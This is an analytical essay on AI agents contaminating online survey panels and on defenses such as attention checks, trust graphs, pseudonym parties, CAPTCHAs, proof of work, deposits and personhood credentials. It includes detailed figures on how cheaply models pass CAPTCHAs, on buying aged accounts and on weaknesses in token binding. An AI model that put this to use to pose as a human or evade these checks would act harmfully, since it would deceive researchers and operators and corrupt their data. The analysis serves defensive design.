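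### One survey and a whole career

An interview covers half an hour, but a panel member may complete hundreds of surveys under one account. Westwood showed that an AI agent could pass nearly all standard attention checks, and the dispute that followed centers on whether such an account history protects survey research. Van der Stigchel and colleagues found the demonstration convincing and extended the warning to reaction-time experiments. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that he had shown much less than his readers supposed.

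They separate three kinds of AI use: a human respondent may get a model's help with some answers, somebody may give an agent a link and have it fill in one survey, or agents may operate their own accounts in a panel and take part repeatedly with no person involved. Westwood's experiment belongs to the second kind. An agent with its own panel account would also have to register, build up a credible record and avoid showing the same oddities as related accounts. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each respondent across surveys and look for anomalies in the whole population, so an agent that passes one questionnaire could still be detected later.

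A record of many tests can be much stronger than a single test. Suppose a test catches an agent only 20% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of people. On one survey, the test is nearly useless. Over 50 surveys, an agent averages ten flags and a person averages half a flag. A panel that removed everyone with three or more flags would catch about 99.9% of the agents and lose about 1.4% of the people.

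The example assumes that errors on different surveys are unrelated, which is least true for the people who most need protection. Someone who dictates answers or types with a switch device may fail the same typing test every time. The calculation also doesn't work against an agent that fails the test no more often than people do, because 50 surveys then don't help tell it apart from a person.

Rothschild and colleagues are right that nobody in this dispute had tested whether agents could last inside a panel, so the question remains open. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the field, rates settings that vet identity as lower risk but notes that no outsider has validated the platforms' countermeasures against determined attackers.

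The dispute also involves commercial interests. Andrew Gordon, who signed the reply, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild, who works at Microsoft Research, used to advise it. They disclosed both ties. The journal *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the group posted it online unchanged.

### Counting the agents in panels

Gordon and Rothschild also took part in the largest attempt to count agents, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. The study recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and ran an automated check of the software environment each one used, with six behavioral measures as a backup. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The estimate for autonomous agents that Sehgal and colleagues cite comes from this study, so the two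 are not independent evidence.

According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the flagged respondents were inconsistent and understood little, while real AI agents that the team ran through the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged respondents were scripted bots rather than language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms were several times larger than any effect of agents.

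In a trial, Prolific's detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. With samples this small, the true error rates could still be between 2% and 3%, and the AI surveys came from only five systems. Prolific paid for the study, and two of the study's authors are Prolific employees. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to join the study, objects that outsiders cannot check the claims because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

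The seven-platform study by Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, produced much higher numbers. The share of respondents who failed at least one useful test was 6% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 11.8% on Cint, 14.3% on Clickworker, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary in the same journal, treats these figures as evidence of significant penetration by bots on every major platform. The data do not support so strong a claim, because Zhang and colleagues call the Prolific rate comparable to that of people tested in person, and some of the failures elsewhere may be real people taking shortcuts.

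CloudResearch, which runs Connect, at first reported that it had found no autonomous agents. In a later, undated post for the company, *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson writes that it has now detected some, at less than a tenth of one percent of traffic. Most were crude, and a handful were "genuinely impressive". That rate is about a hundredth of the failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Connect. CloudResearch counts attempts to take surveys that it is confident came from agents, while Zhang and colleagues count respondents who failed at least one of several tests. Robinson does not describe the company's method, to avoid helping bot builders, so outsiders cannot reconcile the two figures.

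All these studies share a limit, which is that a detector counts only the agents it detects. If a detector catches a share *d* of agents and wrongly flags a share *f* of people, and it flags a share *q* of all respondents, then the share of agents among them is

*a* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Researchers can measure *q* on a platform and *f* on people they know to be real, but they can measure *d* only for agents they have built or bought. The table shows how much the answer depends on *d*.

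| Result | If the tests catch every agent | If they catch half | If they catch a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% flagged, 2.4% of people wrongly flagged (Prolific, Zhang and colleagues) | 3.7% | 7.6% | 47% |
| 1% flagged, nobody wrongly flagged (upper limit outside Mechanical Turk, Prolific-led study) | 1% | 2% | 10% |

The right-hand column is unlikely to describe real panels today. The only agent that Zhang and colleagues' tests never caught was built by someone who knew all the tests, and it cost far more to run than a survey pays. But none of the published counts can rule out the situation in that column, and neither can a commercial promise. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive writes that researchers receive twice the cost of a response if it is found to come from an agent (Bradley, 2026), but the company pays nothing for agents that go undetected.

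### What the record leaves out

An account history is useful only if it records the right things. Research platforms have long kept approval ratings, which show how often researchers accepted a worker's submissions. Retraction Watch reports that the Prolific-led study used participants with high approval ratings, so a good rating evidently did not keep bots off Mechanical Turk. Approval ratings also don't reveal which people get help from a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others.

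Better records could reveal much of the AI use, because a few workers are responsible for most of it. In the same data, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Without those 21 people, the share of assisted submissions would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. One assisted answer is hard to spot, but a worker who relies on ChatGPT week after week gives platforms many chances to notice. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms combine quality signals across studies.

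Without account history, researchers have to look for clues within a single survey. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes how AI-generated responses affected a recent online podiatry survey. It also lists warning signs from earlier studies, such as email addresses that follow the same pattern and similar network addresses. Operators of a closed panel can also check each account's age and past activity.

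The time an account takes to build is a weaker barrier than it seems, because an attacker can age a thousand accounts in the same six months a person needs to age one. Waiting delays an attack and gives the platform longer to notice it, but it limits the number of accounts only if each one also needs something that software cannot copy, such as its own identity document. How much protection that requirement gives depends on the price of an account.

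People can also buy an account with an established history instead of building one, through the trade in worker identification numbers that Litman found on Facebook. The history is genuine, but it describes the seller. A platform may notice a new device or a sudden change in typing, though a new device may only mean that the owner bought a new laptop. An original owner can also hand a well-established account to an agent without selling it. Account history is therefore good evidence of who is acting now only if the platform can detect a change in behavior.

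### Whether friends can tell

Someone who knows the visitor personally can draw on far more than an account record. Wellyanto and colleagues tested how much this helps by having a model imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of the researcher's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted by text with the researcher and the model at the same time, for up to ten minutes, and tried to pick out the researcher.

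Thirteen of the 20 chose correctly. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the result doesn't show whether friends do better than chance. In ten other games, the model competed against a human friend who was also imitating the researcher. The judges chose the model seven times, which could also be due to chance.

The rules kept friends from using their best way to check a suspicious message, which is to ask about something only the two of them know. Players had to discuss set topics instead, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite the *Individual Turing Test*, which used a decade of one volunteer's messages and found that models were far better at fooling strangers than acquaintances. Personal acquaintance therefore probably still helps, although an attacker who has the message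 archive also has many of the shared memories.

When a friend vouches for someone based on text messages, the vouch is only as reliable as the friend's ability to recognize the writer, which depends on how well models can imitate that person. Vouching after meeting in person avoids this problem.

### Trust graphs

An operator who collects vouches can represent them as a trust graph, in which each account is a point and each vouch is a line between two points. The operator starts from a few people it knows to be real and follows the lines outward. An attacker can create any number of accounts that vouch for each other, but the operator won't reach them unless a genuine member is connected to one of them. To get that connection, the attacker has to fool, pay or recruit a genuine member.

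The rules for vouching strongly affect how many fake accounts one dishonest member can bring in. If each member may vouch for five newcomers, who may each vouch for five more, one dishonest member can bring in 780 accounts over four rounds (5 + 25 + 125 + 625). Suppose instead that a member has 20 vouches, each admission uses one, and newcomers can vouch only with those their sponsor gives them. The dishonest member can then never bring in more than 20 accounts, even with software that could create a million. Under this rule, the number of fakes depends on how many genuine members the attacker can win over, and better AI models help only by making them easier to persuade.

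Bought accounts weaken this protection because they come with their connections. If members sell accounts for less than false accounts are worth to an attacker, the attacker can keep buying genuine connections, and nothing unusual appears in the graph. Colluding members are also hard to identify, because ten friends who vouch for each other's second accounts look like ten friends who know many people.

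Operators usually look for clusters, groups of accounts with many connections among themselves and few to anybody else, because large sets of fakes tend to form them. Newly arrived refugees, remote villages that have recently gone online and small religious communities tend to form them too. Operators cannot distinguish these communities from fakes using the graph alone, so loosening a rule to admit the real communities also admits fakes.

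Individuals with few contacts have the same difficulty. An elderly person who lives alone may have nobody in the graph to vouch for them. Operators could discourage careless vouching by penalizing members who vouch for accounts that turn out to be fake, but this would make members less willing to vouch for people they know only slightly, which is the help an isolated person needs.

### Pseudonym parties

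A pseudonym party, an idea associated with the computer scientist Bryan Ford, replaces vouching by friends with gatherings held in many places at exactly the same time. The organizers close the doors at a set time, such as noon, then let people out one by one and give each a single digital token. Nobody shows an identity document or gives a name. Because no one can be in two rooms at once, no one gets two tokens. The token is a kind of personhood credential, which shows that its holder is one distinct person without revealing who. It expires when the next party takes place.

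This relies on physical presence rather than on judging who seems human, so better language models don't help an agent collect a token. An attacker who wants 100 tokens needs 100 people to attend, or a dishonest organizer who hands out extra tokens. Observers from other towns can make this kind of cheating harder by counting the people who leave and comparing that number with the tokens issued.

A pseudonym party shows that each token went to a different person, but not who uses it afterwards. An attendee can sell the token or give it to an agent to use for the rest of the year. The operator may limit each token to one account, which caps the number of agent-run accounts at the number of people willing to hand over their tokens, but this does not show that a person writes what an account posts.

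The fixed time is the method's strength and its main drawback. Nurses on shift, parents of small children, prisoners, hospital patients and people who live hours away miss the party. A second session for them would let people who attended the first collect another token, unless the organizers recorded attendance, which would end the party's anonymity. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that strict biometric checks in surveys would drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry, whom online research was especially useful for reaching. A party keeps no registry, but those same people would have to appear in public at a place and time publicly known in advance.

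## The cost and number of attempts

A pseudonym party works because people must travel to it to get a token, and nobody can collect two. Operators of other checks can also raise the cost of an attempt and limit the number of attempts, which helps when an agent passes only some of the time.

### When an attack pays

Suppose each attempt at a check costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and that a pass is worth *V*. On average, the attack pays when

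*pV* > *c*.

If each attempt costs *c* and passes with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts per pass on average, at a cost of *c*/*p*. The operator can raise that cost by lowering the pass rate or making each attempt more expensive. It can also make a pass worth less, for example by restricting what new accounts can do.

Some attackers need only one pass, and they care about the chance of getting at least one in *k* tries. If the tries are independent, that chance is

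1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The table applies this to two agents' pass rates on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs. The last row shows the result if the site requires two consecutive puzzles.

| Pass rate | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (GPT-5.2) | 5.9% | 26% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 3.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 3.2% | 15% | 48% | 96% |
| 0.1% (Gemini 3 Flash, two puzzles) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

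A second puzzle is a strong defense against this agent, but it takes honest visitors another half a minute. If failures are independent, it also lowers the pass rate among people without a computing background from 85% to about 73%.

The formula is less reliable when a site uses only one type of puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.2% over 27 types but scored zero on 19 of them. Twenty tries at one of those 19 might all fail, while 20 tries at Red Dot, which it passed 15% of the time, would almost certainly include a pass. Even a score of zero is only weak evidence that an agent can't pass, because an agent that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true pass rate of up to about 14%.

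### What a pass on the new puzzles costs

Liu and colleagues reported the cost of running each model on their puzzles. They ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 135 puzzles and the other four models on all 519, so the total costs are not directly comparable. The table shows each model's total cost divided by the number of puzzles it solved, counted from its scores on each puzzle type.

| Model | Puzzles | Total cost | Passes | Cost per pass |
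|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | $3,122 | 8 | $390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | $224 | 4 | $56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | $50.10 | 6 | $8.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | $28.30 | 5 | $5.66 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 519 | $26.60 | 6 | $4.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | $6.50 | 14 | $0.46 |

Using the published average of 3.2% instead would give Gemini 3 Flash a cost of $0.39 per pass. That average weights every puzzle type equally, including two types on which the model did well but which have only 8 and 11 puzzles.

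Liu and colleagues' conclusion that their puzzles make automated attacks "financially ruinous regardless of the compute budget" holds for GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini 3 Flash, which cost about 840 times less per pass, and an attacker would choose the cheapest model. The total cost given for Gemini 3 Flash looks low, since at 18,500 reasoning tokens per puzzle it works out at less than 70 cents per million tokens. But even if the true cost was five times higher, a pass would cost about $2.30.

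Whether 46 cents is enough depends on what the puzzle protects. That amount would deter someone who wants free email accounts to resell for a cent each, but not someone who can collect a $5 sign-up bonus with each account.

The weakest puzzle type also has a large effect on the cost. With written hints, Gemini 3 Flash solved 33 puzzles, 20 of them Red Dot. If the hints did not change the running cost, a pass would have cost about 20 cents, or about 48 cents without Red Dot. An operator can therefore raise the cost per pass more by removing one weak type than by adding several strong ones.

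The same pattern appears in other tests. *COGNITION* (2025) estimated that AI models could solve the easier types of CAPTCHA for less than 10 cents per success, while six hard types cost 10 to 100 times as much. It called the hard types economically unattractive to attackers "under current pricing", but the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling.

### What hired people charge

An attacker can pay a person to solve a puzzle no matter how hard it is for a machine, so the price of that person's time limits how much protection any puzzle can give.

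Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the paid CAPTCHA-solving trade as customers and as workers. For up to four months, they sent a CAPTCHA every five minutes to each of eight solving services, which charged between $1 and $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The median answer took 14 seconds, and most services got 86% to 89% right. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to 75 cents or less by 2010, as hiring moved from Eastern Europe to countries with lower wages, such as Bangladesh and Vietnam.

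*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) puts current prices at $1 to $4 per thousand passes, or 0.1 to 0.4 cents each, so the lowest price has hardly changed in 16 years.

Human solvers would probably charge more for the new puzzles, because they take longer. Motoyama and colleagues observed a similar price increase after Microsoft introduced a CAPTCHA with pictures of cats and dogs on one of its sites in December 2009. Within about five weeks, a solving service offered to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Its workers took a median of 39 seconds, compared with 17 for ordinary CAPTCHAs. If solvers charged double today's highest price for a Next-Gen puzzle, a pass would cost 0.8 cents, less than a fiftieth of what Gemini 3 Flash cost.

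Attackers who want many accounts therefore pay what human solvers charge, and a better model would not change that immediately. Gemini 3 Flash cost about 1.25 cents per attempt, so even if it had solved every puzzle, it would have cost more than a hired person. An agent running on the attacker's own computer could be cheaper than either.

In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues calculated that if a program to solve one type of CAPTCHA cost $10,000 to write and worked 30% of the time, an attacker would have to use it 65 million times before it became cheaper than paying people. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before that. A general-purpose model removes most of the development cost, so an attacker no longer loses a large investment when a website changes its puzzle.

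A CAPTCHA can be useful even if it costs an attacker only a fraction of a cent to solve. Motoyama and colleagues used a study of drug advertising by email to estimate that a spam message earned about a thousandth of a cent. A CAPTCHA that cost 0.1 cents to solve would make a new email account unprofitable until it had sent about 100 messages, which gives the provider time to notice and close it. They concluded that a site should rely on CAPTCHAs until the attacker breaks even and add more expensive defenses, such as text-message checks, at that point.

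Operators can also make it harder for attackers to use human labor. *ThermoCAPTCHA* points out that many CAPTCHAs issue a token that is not tied to the browser that earned it, so an attacker can use a token earned by a worker elsewhere. Binding the token to the original browser would force the worker to take part in the attacker's session. This should raise the price of the labor, though nobody knows by how much.

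### What an agent earns from a survey

Passing verification on a paid survey is worth roughly what the survey pays. Rilla and colleagues paid people £0.75 (about $1) and calculated the cost of completing the same survey with each of their nine agents.

| Agent | Cost per completed survey |
|---|---|
| Three open models on a home computer | Electricity only |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.04 |
| Browser Use | $0.05 |
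| Perplexity Comet, GPT Agent | $0.50 |
| GPT-4o | $0.60 |
| Manus | $1.81 |

If the researchers had accepted every response, only Manus would have lost money. GPT-4o would have broken even with 60% of its responses accepted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 4%. The slowest open model took about ten and a half minutes per survey, so the electricity for each survey would have cost only a few cents even if the computer had drawn a full kilowatt.

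These figures leave out the cost of the computer and the setup time. Rilla and colleagues say the figures do not establish that such agents would be profitable at scale. The agents also failed some of the study's checks, and avoiding detection can be expensive. The expert-built agent in Zhang and colleagues' contest, for example, cost far more to run than the survey paid.

But the cost of running an AI is no longer enough to protect a survey. The slowest home computer in the study could complete about 138 surveys a day, worth about $138. Getting invited to that many surveys without drawing attention would be much harder, so the supply of believable accounts now limits this kind of fraud more than the cost of AI does.

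Payment is also the wrong measure for an attacker whose motive isn't money. Someone who wants to change the result of a political poll might be willing to spend several dollars on each response.

### What a puzzle costs an honest visitor

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 Mechanical Turk workers each solve ten unmodified CAPTCHAs from the companies that supply them. The table compares the workers' results with the best figures the team found in published research on automated solvers.

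| Type | People's time | People's accuracy | Programs' time | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9 to 15 s | 50% to 84% | Under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15 to 26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18 to 32 s | 71% to 81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Slider puzzle (Geetest) | 28 to 30 s | Not measured | 5.3 s | 96% |

By 2023, people already took about as long as programs to solve these puzzles, or longer. The accuracy figures for distorted text are approximate because they are based on how often participants agreed with each other.

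CAPTCHA solving times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old took about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. People also took 27% longer on average when the CAPTCHA was part of creating an account than when they knew they were in a CAPTCHA study, which suggests that ordinary usability tests underestimate the delay.

In a separate test, 174 of 574 participants (30%) gave up before finishing. Participants were more than twice as likely to give up in the account-creation version. A website would probably lose less than 30% of its visitors to one puzzle, since these participants faced ten in a row for little pay. But almost half of those who quit the account-creation version did so before solving the first puzzle.

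Checkboxes annoy people much less than image puzzles do. In *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a large study of reCAPTCHA v2 in real use, 40% of participants found the image puzzles annoying, compared with fewer than 10% for the checkbox. Rijo reports that when the web company Cloudflare replaced puzzles with its puzzle-free Turnstile service, it said the average time in a challenge fell from 32 seconds to about one.

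Puzzles take time to solve, and attackers can buy that time where it is cheapest. If an honest visitor's time is worth $10 an hour, a reCAPTCHA image puzzle costs that person 4 to 7 cents, while an attacker pays a solver at most 0.4 cents. A harder puzzle raises both costs, but the honest visitor's by far more.

### Other ways to raise the price

*Rate limits* reduce the number of tries. With five tries instead of 20, Gemini 3 Flash's chance of passing a Next-Gen puzzle at least once falls from 48% to 15%. The limit has little effect on honest visitors. The oldest person in Liu and colleagues' study, who failed a third of the puzzles, would fail five in a row less than 1% of the time if failures were independent.

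It is hard to decide whose attempts to count together. In 2010 many forums blocked a network address after five to seven failures, but an attacker with 1,000 addresses gets 5,000 attempts, enough for about 150 accounts at the same pass rate. Students in a dormitory, however, may share one address and be locked out by a neighbor's failures. A site's supplier may also impose a limit. Google's free version of reCAPTCHA v3 covers a million assessments a month, and Rijo reports that beyond this it gives every visitor a score of 0.9 without visible warning, so a busy site has to monitor its traffic.

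*Proof of work* makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page loads. Anubis, a program released in January 2025 and adopted by the software projects GNOME and FFmpeg, uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without calculating it. The browser tries inputs until the result starts with a set number of zeros. If the result is written in base 16, each additional zero makes the search 16 times longer on average. The site needs only one calculation to check the answer.

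Better AI models do not weaken proof of work, because it does not test whether a visitor is human. But computing is cheap. If an attacker rents a processor core for four cents an hour, the calculation would have to keep that core busy for 90 seconds to cost as much as the cheapest human solver, 0.1 cents. An old phone might need several minutes for the same work. At a more tolerable two seconds of work per page, copying ten million pages would cost only about $220 in computing. Proof of work can slow down a program that does this and spread out the load on a website, but it is a weak defense for anything worth more than a fraction of a cent. It also makes honest visitors wait and drains their batteries, with the greatest effect on those with the oldest devices.

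*Deposits* can cost an attacker much more. The visitor hands over a sum *D*, and the operator returns it unless the account turns out to be abusive. If the operator keeps the deposit after a share *q* of attempts, the attack pays only when

*pV* > *c* + *qD*.

With a $5 deposit and a 20% chance of losing it, each attempt costs the attacker an extra dollar on average, hundreds of times the price of a solved CAPTCHA. If the operator also wrongly keeps the deposits of 1% of honest users, the average honest user loses 5 cents, but each person affected loses the whole $5. A deposit also shuts out people who cannot pay online or cannot spare the money, and a payment usually identifies the payer.

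A fee has the same drawbacks, and honest users do not get it back. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that paid subscriptions burden people with low incomes most and do not stop the most profitable kinds of abuse. Checking for a valid credit card without charging it is cheaper for users, but attackers can get around the check with virtual cards.

*Delayed payment* suits surveys because the platform already owes the participant money. Suppose a platform uses the weak test described earlier, which catches an agent on 20% of surveys and wrongly flags a person on 1%. It holds all payments until an account has completed 40 surveys, then refuses to pay any account with three or more flags. About 99% of agents would receive no payment. An agent that spends 4 cents per survey would spend $1.60 for an expected income of about 32 cents.

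Honest participants would have to wait to receive $40, and about one in 130 would lose it unfairly. This would be a serious burden on someone who depends on the income, so the platform would need a quick and fair appeal process. The calculation again assumes that flags on different surveys are independent.

*Scarce accounts* make attackers pay for each identity. By 2010, Google had begun to ask for confirmation by text message after suspicious sign-ups, such as several from one address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for about $8 per thousand, then became hard to buy at any price. This evidence is anecdotal, and the effect has probably faded, since Adler and colleagues write that attackers can now easily acquire virtual phone numbers. Phone numbers also help companies track people across sites, so an ideal identifier would be hard to get twice and useless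 for tracking.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials as such an identifier. A credential proves that its holder is a person without revealing who they are. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to link a person's activity on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

The issuer, which might be a government, a charity or a company, first checks that the applicant has not already received a credential, using an identity document, a body measurement or vouching by other members. The applicant's device then creates a pair of numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones, and the private key never leaves the applicant.

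To open an account, the holder proves to the website that they have a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. They use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the website does not learn which key they hold.

The website also has to detect whether the same person has signed up before. To allow this, the holder's device combines the private key with the website's name to calculate a number called a nullifier. The same person always produces the same nullifier on the same website, so a repeated nullifier reveals a second sign-up. The number is different on another website, and neither website can use it to work out the private key.

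The cap on attempts now applies to each person instead of each network address. A site can allow three accounts per credential, or five failed tries a day, and a banned user cannot return under a new name. A better language model does not help an attacker get more credentials, because enrollment includes a physical step and no known method can efficiently break the mathematics behind the proof.

There may be several issuers, each with its own limit of one credential per person. Some people may then open up to three accounts on a website that accepts three issuers. Adler and colleagues prefer this to a single issuer because it gives users a choice, and three accounts are much less dangerous than 1,000.

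### World ID

World ID, formerly part of a project called Worldcoin, is the largest system of this kind that Adler and colleagues describe. A device called the Orb scans each applicant's iris to check that nobody enrolls twice. In July 2024 the project announced 6 million sign-ups. Two comparable systems, Idena and Proof of Humanity, had only thousands of members in 2022.

*Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later design study with almost the same title, calls the iris a "conclusive" marker of a single person. This is too strong, partly because every new applicant has to be compared with everyone already enrolled. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, the chance that the system wrongly turns away a new applicant as a duplicate is

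1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ,

where *N* is the number of people enrolled. This is the formula for repeated attempts again, but here the growing number works against honest people. With a false match rate of one in a billion and 6 million members, the system would reject about 0.6% of new applicants. With a billion members, it would reject 63%. A system that intends to cover the world therefore needs a far lower error rate than one that covers a town, or some other way to settle apparent duplicates.

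Adler and colleagues do not endorse any particular system. Several of them worked at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, which led World ID's early development. They disclose this connection and thank a Tools for Humanity employee for contributing to their ideas.

### Renting, theft, power and exclusion

A person can obtain a credential honestly and then let someone else's agent use it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a credential can verify any number of accounts on one site, much as solving services appeared for CAPTCHAs. They propose limiting the number of accounts per credential. People would probably also want a higher price for their only credential than for a few seconds of puzzle-solving, and a credential that expires soon is worth less to a buyer.

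This makes large networks of fake accounts much more expensive, but it is less effective where a single account can earn money repeatedly. Someone who rents a credential for $20 and has an agent use it to take $1 surveys, at a cost of 4 cents each, breaks even after 21 surveys. If the rental market moved toward low wages, as CAPTCHA-solving did, the price would also depend on how little the poorest credential holders would accept.

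Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a website would struggle to notice when a verified user hands an account to an agent. They suggest making such arrangements open by letting a person attach a credential to an AI assistant, so that the website counts the assistant's activity against that person's limit. This would suit a marketplace or a ticket seller, which mainly cares how much each person does, but it would not help a survey researcher who needs a human's answers.

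A thief can use a stolen credential until the owner or issuer cancels it. The issuer could cancel it and give the owner a new one, but an issuer that has kept no record of who holds which credential cannot tell which one to cancel. If it replaces credentials on request without checking, people can collect several. Adler and colleagues favor short expiry dates, so that a stolen credential soon stops working and an owner who has lost one can soon get another. Owners then have to renew more often, which is hardest for people who have to travel to enroll or who find the technology difficult.

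An issuer also gains power over its users. It could refuse credentials to people it dislikes, secretly create extra ones for itself, or demand more information than it needs. Independent audits and published software would make some of this easier to detect. Having several issuers would let people avoid one they distrust, but each additional issuer raises the number of accounts an attacker can open. Websites also gain power, through bans that users cannot evade. Such a ban is useful against a spammer but harsh for someone who broke a rule by accident, so a site that relies on credentials needs clear rules and a way to appeal.

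Some people could not get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may lose theirs. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Biometric systems would reach more people, since almost everyone has an iris or a fingerprint, but they involve sensitive data and may make more errors for some groups than for others. Adler and colleagues recommend offering several ways to enroll and using credentials for optional features instead of basic access. They add that credentials might help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity and cannot use many online services.

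The optional approach may not stay optional for long. Adler and colleagues argue that once trustworthy AI assistants can prove that a real person stands behind them, assistants without that proof will look suspicious. The same reasoning applies to people. If most users of a forum have a verified badge, readers may distrust anyone without one, including refugees who could not get a credential and dissidents who were afraid to ask for one.
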